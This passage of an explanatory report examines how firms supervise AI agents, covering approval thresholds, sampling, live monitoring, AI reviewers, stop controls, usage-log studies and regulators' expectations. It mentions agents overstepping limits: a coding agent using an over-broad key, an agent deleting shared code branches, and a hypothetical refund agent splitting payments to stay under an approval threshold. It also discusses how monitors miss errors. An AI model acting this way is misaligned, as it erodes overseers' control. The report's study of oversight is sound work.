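| Unit | 4,900 of these customers only wanted information, and 700 received a refund | 700 |
| Who handles failures | An outside call centre approved 400 of the refunds before payment | 300 |
| Date | The figures come from a trial, and employees now approve larger refunds, including 180 of these | 120 |
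| Independent record | An auditor finds the other 120 in the payment log, with no earlier review | 120 |

The agent now pays about 120 refunds a month without prior review, or 1.2% of all requests. The retailer's 80% figure would be misleading because of the call centre, but even without the call centre, the agent would have decided only 700 refunds, or 7% of requests. The other answers still matter because a wrong payment date can cost a customer a late fee.

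The first thing to check is the unit a figure counts, because it determines what the other checks apply to. Klarna counted conversations, Commonwealth Bank counted calls and Saniger allegedly quoted a figure for completed purchases, but none of these figures counts decisions made by software. The consultancy surveys have a similar problem when they count companies that permit a practice.

Companies should report how often exceptions occur, because "edge cases" could mean one purchase in a thousand or, if the charges against Saniger are right, nearly all of them. They should also count customers who hang up or close the chat separately, because a company that treats every abandoned conversation as resolved can improve its resolution rate by making human staff harder to reach.

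When software fails, someone has to finish the job, and the company may not count that person. At Presto, a worker abroad did this, and later a restaurant employee did. The customer can also end up doing it, if a bot tells her to contact the shop herself. A claim about only one group, such as "no action by store staff", may be accurate but leave out work done by others.

These claims need dates because companies quickly expand or scale back their automated systems. Klarna's first figures covered a single month, so quoting them in 2026 would leave out both the hiring and the larger workload claimed later. Presto's 70% figure came from a pilot that most of its restaurants did not have.

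An independent record is the hardest evidence to find and the most useful, since a company can get all the other answers wrong or refuse to give them. Employees and the press can provide one, as well as regulators. Employees at Commonwealth Bank knew how busy the phones were, and the press questioned Nate's automation almost three years before prosecutors brought charges. Klarna's figure of 700 agents is plausible but unverified, because no outside count has been published.

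## How firms supervise agents, and how often people step in

A company can let an agent pay refunds without anyone reading the requests first and still limit how much the agent spends, check some cases afterwards, or switch it off. These methods take different amounts of staff time and miss different errors.

Suppose an online retailer's agent settles 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. An employee needs three minutes to read a case properly. Suppose also that 3% of refunds exceed $200, that errors are equally common among large and small refunds, and that software can flag 5% of cases that contain half the errors. The table compares four ways of choosing which cases employees read.

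| What employees read | Cases a day | Staff time a day | Wrong decisions among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour days | 100 |
| Refunds above $200 | 300 | 15 hours | 3 |
| A random 2% | 200 | 10 hours | 2 |
| The riskiest 5%, chosen by software | 500 | 25 hours | 50 |

### Approving every decision

If a person must approve every refund, the retailer needs 63 reviewers, before allowing for breaks and holidays. The agent would save little, because the reviewers could probably settle many of the requests themselves in the same time. The retailer will therefore be tempted to speed up the reviews. At nine seconds per case, the reviews would take 25 working hours a day, which just over three people could cover, but they would not have time to read the files. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent even less time per case when they signed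 refusals in batches.

Approving each step is harder still. An agent that takes 12 steps per refund would need 120,000 approvals a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep confirming an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve. An approval given without thought can be worse than none, because colleagues may assume that someone has checked the case.

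### Approving decisions above a threshold

The retailer could require approval only for refunds above $200. If those refunds average $500 and the rest average $30, two employees would review 3% of the cases and approve $150,000 of the $441,000 that the agent pays out each day, or about a third.

A threshold based on the amount paid works badly when that amount is a poor guide to the harm. If the agent wrongly refuses a $300 claim, it pays nothing, so the case never reaches the threshold. The retailer can fix this by applying the threshold to the amount claimed. The agent may also refund a $600 order in three payments of $200, none of which needs approval. To catch this, the retailer would have to add up each customer's refunds over a week or a month.

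Firms can also base triggers for human review on things other than money. The framework for AI agents from IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, suggests human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. The Paypers reports that one British financial firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, which its chatbot uses to flag people who may need a human adviser. Such triggers fit the risk better than a sum of money does, but they are less reliable, because software may miss signs that a customer is confused, whereas it can always check whether a refund exceeds $200.

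### Limits on money and permissions

A firm can set hard limits on an agent's payments that work without a human reviewer. The payment system could reject any refund above $1,000 and stop paying once the day's total reaches $600,000, whatever the agent decides. This limits the loss, but the daily limit has to be high enough for busy days. On an ordinary day with $441,000 in valid refunds, the system would still let the agent pay another $159,000 to people who were owed nothing.

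Permissions limit what an agent can do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes several such limits, based on interviews with teams that run agents. One agent diagnoses faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Some agents can write changes, but only in a closed test environment, where other software checks the result before anyone uses it.

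These controls fail when someone grants more access than the task needs, as happened with the digital key that PocketOS's coding agent found. They also don't stop an incorrect refund that is within the limit.

### Reading a sample afterwards

Reviewing a random 2% sample of decisions takes ten hours a day. The sample contains, on average, two of the day's 100 wrong decisions, and on about 13% of days it contains none. Sampling therefore corrects very few mistakes, and a single disastrous decision has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample.

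Sampling is much better at showing whether the agent has got worse. Over five days the reviewers read 1,000 cases and, at the usual error rate, find about ten mistakes. If an update doubles the error rate, they will find about 20. A retailer that investigates whenever reviewers find at least 16 mistakes in a week would catch a doubled error rate in about 84% of the weeks it occurs, and would raise a false alarm in about 5% of normal weeks. But by the end of the first week after the update, the agent would have made about 1,000 wrong decisions instead of the usual 500.

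Companies can find more errors by reviewing the cases that are likely to be wrong. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second language model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts read the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, they would miss mistakes in the answers that the second model scored highly.

### Watching agents as they work

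The agent makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or about one every three seconds. An employee who monitors it live can't follow individual refunds, so she watches totals on a dashboard. Suppose refunds average $55,000 an hour and an alarm sounds when they rise 25% above that. A fault that adds $5 to every refund would cost the retailer $50,000 a day but raise the total by only 11%, too little to set off the alarm.

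Live monitoring also depends on a person staying alert while almost nothing goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite automation research showing that people who only watch a system lose track of what it is doing, which they need to know to intervene.

OpenAI tried to deal with this in Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator required the user to watch it work. This safeguard is reasonable for one person with one agent, but a company can't use it for thousands of decisions an hour.

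### A second AI as reviewer

Software can read every case, and some coding tools already use one AI system to check another. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes such a system in the company's programming tool, where fixed rules and closed test environments handle most actions and a classifier judges whether the rest are safe. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something narrower. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once.

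These are a vendor's figures about its own product. They show that the classifier rarely interrupts people, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

Anthropic built a similar classifier, mainly to stop an agent from doing more than the user asked or making honest mistakes. In one example from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of some code. The agent began deleting versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

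A second AI is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the retailer's reviewing model caught 80% of the agent's 100 daily errors and wrongly flagged 2% of its sound decisions, employees would have 278 cases to read. This would take about 14 hours and uncover 80 real errors, which is far better than checking a random sample. But if the reviewer made the same mistake as the agent in half of the 100 cases, it would miss those 50 errors and, at the same 80% rate, another ten of the remaining 50. Sixty errors would then get through instead of 20.

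The retailer can reduce this overlap by using a reviewing model from a different developer. It can also give that model the customer's original messages and photographs instead of the agent's summary, which may already contain the mistake.

### Stopping an agent

A stop control halts an agent but doesn't reverse what it has already done. The retailer's agent makes about 21 decisions a minute. If staff take 30 minutes to notice a fault and another ten to stop the agent, it will have made about 830 decisions. Reversing them requires separate tools, such as a record that groups related actions so staff can undo them together.

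The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or a similar procedure in high-risk systems. IMDA recommends running this control separately from the agent so that the agent can't interfere with it. Stopping an agent can do damage if it has cancelled a customer's order but not yet refunded her. A firm may therefore prefer to start with a milder step, such as slowing the agent down, or removing its access to payments while letting it continue to answer questions.

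When a firm stops an agent, someone else has to do its work. A three-day stop would leave the retailer with 30,000 unanswered requests, which would take 1,500 hours to read, and it no longer has 63 people for the job. Managers who know this may hesitate to stop the agent. The FCA expects financial firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems, according to The Paypers. Without a fallback, a firm may be unable to use its stop button in practice.

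### How far agents run before a person intervenes

Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how developers combine these methods. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 systems in the survey that were in use or in a pilot.

Among the 60 systems with available data, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One health insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, although it decides how to carry out each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a closed test environment.

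An agent can finish a task in a few steps without a person approving the result. A refund agent, for example, can read the claim, check the carrier's record, apply the policy and pay the customer in four steps. If no person is involved until a complaint arrives a week later, the decision took effect without review. The figures are better evidence that developers keep agents' tasks short than that people check the outcomes.

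The same caution applies to the finding that 74% of 31 systems relied on people to evaluate their output. That figure includes both experts who test an agent during development and employees who check its work in use. In the systems described in the interviews, people often made the final decision. Engineers at one company, for instance, decide whether to carry out the repairs an agent recommends. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can spot and correct an error before it reaches a customer.

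Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and events about agents, so their sample probably overrepresents enthusiastic and skilled developers. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also a year old, and firms may have loosened their controls since.

### What usage logs record

Logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on what developers say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines two sets of logs from late 2025 and early 2026. One contains entire working sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

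By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned off these approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they switch from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and intervening.

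In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying a correction or missing technical information, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, those users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information in about 3% of turns. The logs don't show how many mistakes they missed in the remaining turns.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

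| Measure in the sample of tool calls | Share |
|---|---|
| Came from an agent with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Appeared to involve a person in some way | 73% |
| The same, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| Appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| Belonged to software engineering | nearly 50% |

The 0.8% share of irreversible actions is only partly reassuring, because most actions are preparatory. If an agent reads 49 records and then wrongly sends a customer a refusal, only 2% of its actions are irreversible, but the task still ends with an irreversible action. In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions.

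The 73% figure is also based on a much looser test than whether a person approved each action. Anthropic used Claude to classify whether a person was involved, based on the surrounding text, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. The true share could be higher, because a customer's employees may review an agent's output in a system that Anthropic can't see. It could also be lower, if the instructions mention an approval that people give without checking what they are approving.

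The logs are even weaker evidence about banks, insurers and shops, because finance, customer service and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent of the tool calls. Some agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. All the data come from a single vendor, which benefits if customers believe that its agents are safe to run unsupervised.

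### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. The developers supervised their agents by setting limits before giving them a task, working out a plan with them, watching them run and reviewing the code at the end. A log of approvals and interruptions would miss much of the limit-setting and planning, which can prevent mistakes.

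The developers also took shortcuts. Some found it hard to review code they hadn't written, so they treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests can miss a misunderstood request, as in the free-delivery example. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews for another shortcut, assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

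Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed work for Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells coding agents. The interviews can't show how common the developers' habits are. The researchers expect other users to find supervision harder, because these developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who reads a wrong decision may still approve it, especially if errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the retailer's reviewers also missed 30% of errors, 63 people reading every case would still let 30 wrong decisions through each day. Reading a refund request is a different task, so the true figure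 could be much lower or higher.

People also tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment in Germany, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be, but not how often it causes harm in hospitals.

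Mitchell and colleagues review similar findings about language models. People take a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate, and they are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. The retailer could ask reviewers to decide some cases before seeing the agent's decision, which would take more time but make their agreement more informative.

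A company could also test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If they catch 14 of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 70% of such errors, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Few companies that advertise human review publish such a figure. Without one, the number of cases reviewed is a poor guide to how many mistakes were corrected.

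### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. An agent adds to the problem by producing more text and actions than anyone can follow, and by sending so many approval requests that people stop reading them.

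They also suggest that users' fatigue may make later models worse. Developers train language models partly on people's reactions, so if tired users approve poor work, later models may learn that such work is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them regain an overview of the task. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised in the work itself.

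Some direct evidence for the loss of skill comes from a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, which looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of these examinations before the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths, and in about 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports.

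In Anthropic's logs, experienced users interrupt agents more often than less experienced users do, which is the best evidence that long use doesn't simply make people passive. Approving every action is a poor test of attention, and a developer who ignores routine steps may have more attention left for the important ones. Anthropic argues that supervisors need to be able to intervene when it matters, but don't need to approve everything.

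This reply is convincing about approvals but doesn't settle the question of skill. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, and those who reached 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start. The logs also don't show whether users intervened at the right moments. A developer supervises an agent on her own project and will suffer if it fails. A clerk who reviews strangers' refunds for eight hours has less reason to stay alert and fewer chances to practise. The warning by Mitchell and colleagues probably applies more to such clerks than to most of the people in Anthropic's data.

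### What regulators expect

Financial regulators mostly accept that people can't approve everything an agent does. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to be proportionate to the risk and doesn't require human approval of every action. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has taken a similar view. CNA reported that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called in June for tighter safeguards because agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

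On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for British firms, including 20 short case studies. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys or receives as part of another product, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Good practice includes defining in advance when a case must go to a person, and monitoring results for customers after launch.

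The FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). It found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, The Paypers reports. A retailer would make this mistake if it let its agent make larger refunds but kept its old alarm settings.

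The FCA's guidance creates no new rules. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will probably ask more of firms as they give AI greater autonomy, and parts of the guidance may be less relevant to firms whose employees still make the decisions. The FCA sets no minimum sample or time per review, so each firm has to judge whether three minutes or nine seconds counts as a meaningful review.

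The FCA's Mills Review also calls for the regulator to use agents itself. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA is developing one to help supervise about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets. The review says the FCA will have to decide how sensitive this monitoring should be, so that firms aren't discouraged from taking reasonable risks. Like the retailer, the regulator will then have to choose which alerts its staff should read.

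Outside finance, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, has published guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. The CMA considers a business responsible for what its agent does, much as it would be for an employee's actions, even if another company supplied the agent. It says businesses should check that their agents work properly and correct problems quickly. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so a retailer has reason to look for payments its agent wrongly refused as well as those it wrongly made.

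Banks also have to follow guidance on model risk, the danger that a faulty or misused model leads to bad decisions. In 2011 American regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Reviewers have to do more than provide a signature, but the guidance applies to the model as a whole and doesn't require anyone to look at each decision.

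Agents do not fit easily into such frameworks. The AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA run with outside experts, discussed this in June (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Members said that banks often class generative AI as high risk under the British principles on model risk, which can make it hard to match controls to the actual danger. They recommended testing the whole system as well as its parts, because a supplier may update one model without the others.

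The planned reports on significant AI failures and near misses may be the FCA's most practical step. Jessica Rusu, who leads the FCA's work on data, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority, according to Legal 500. If an agent tries to pay a supplier £90,000 twice and a spending limit blocks the second payment, nobody loses money, but the attempt reveals a fault that another firm's limits might not catch.

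If "significant" is defined broadly, the FCA would receive many trivial reports, because nearly every organisation in EY's survey reported some issue or near miss with an agent. A firm must also notice a near miss before it can report one. When a second AI blocks an action and the agent tries something else, as Cursor's system allows, employees may never learn of it unless the firm records the block and someone reads the record.
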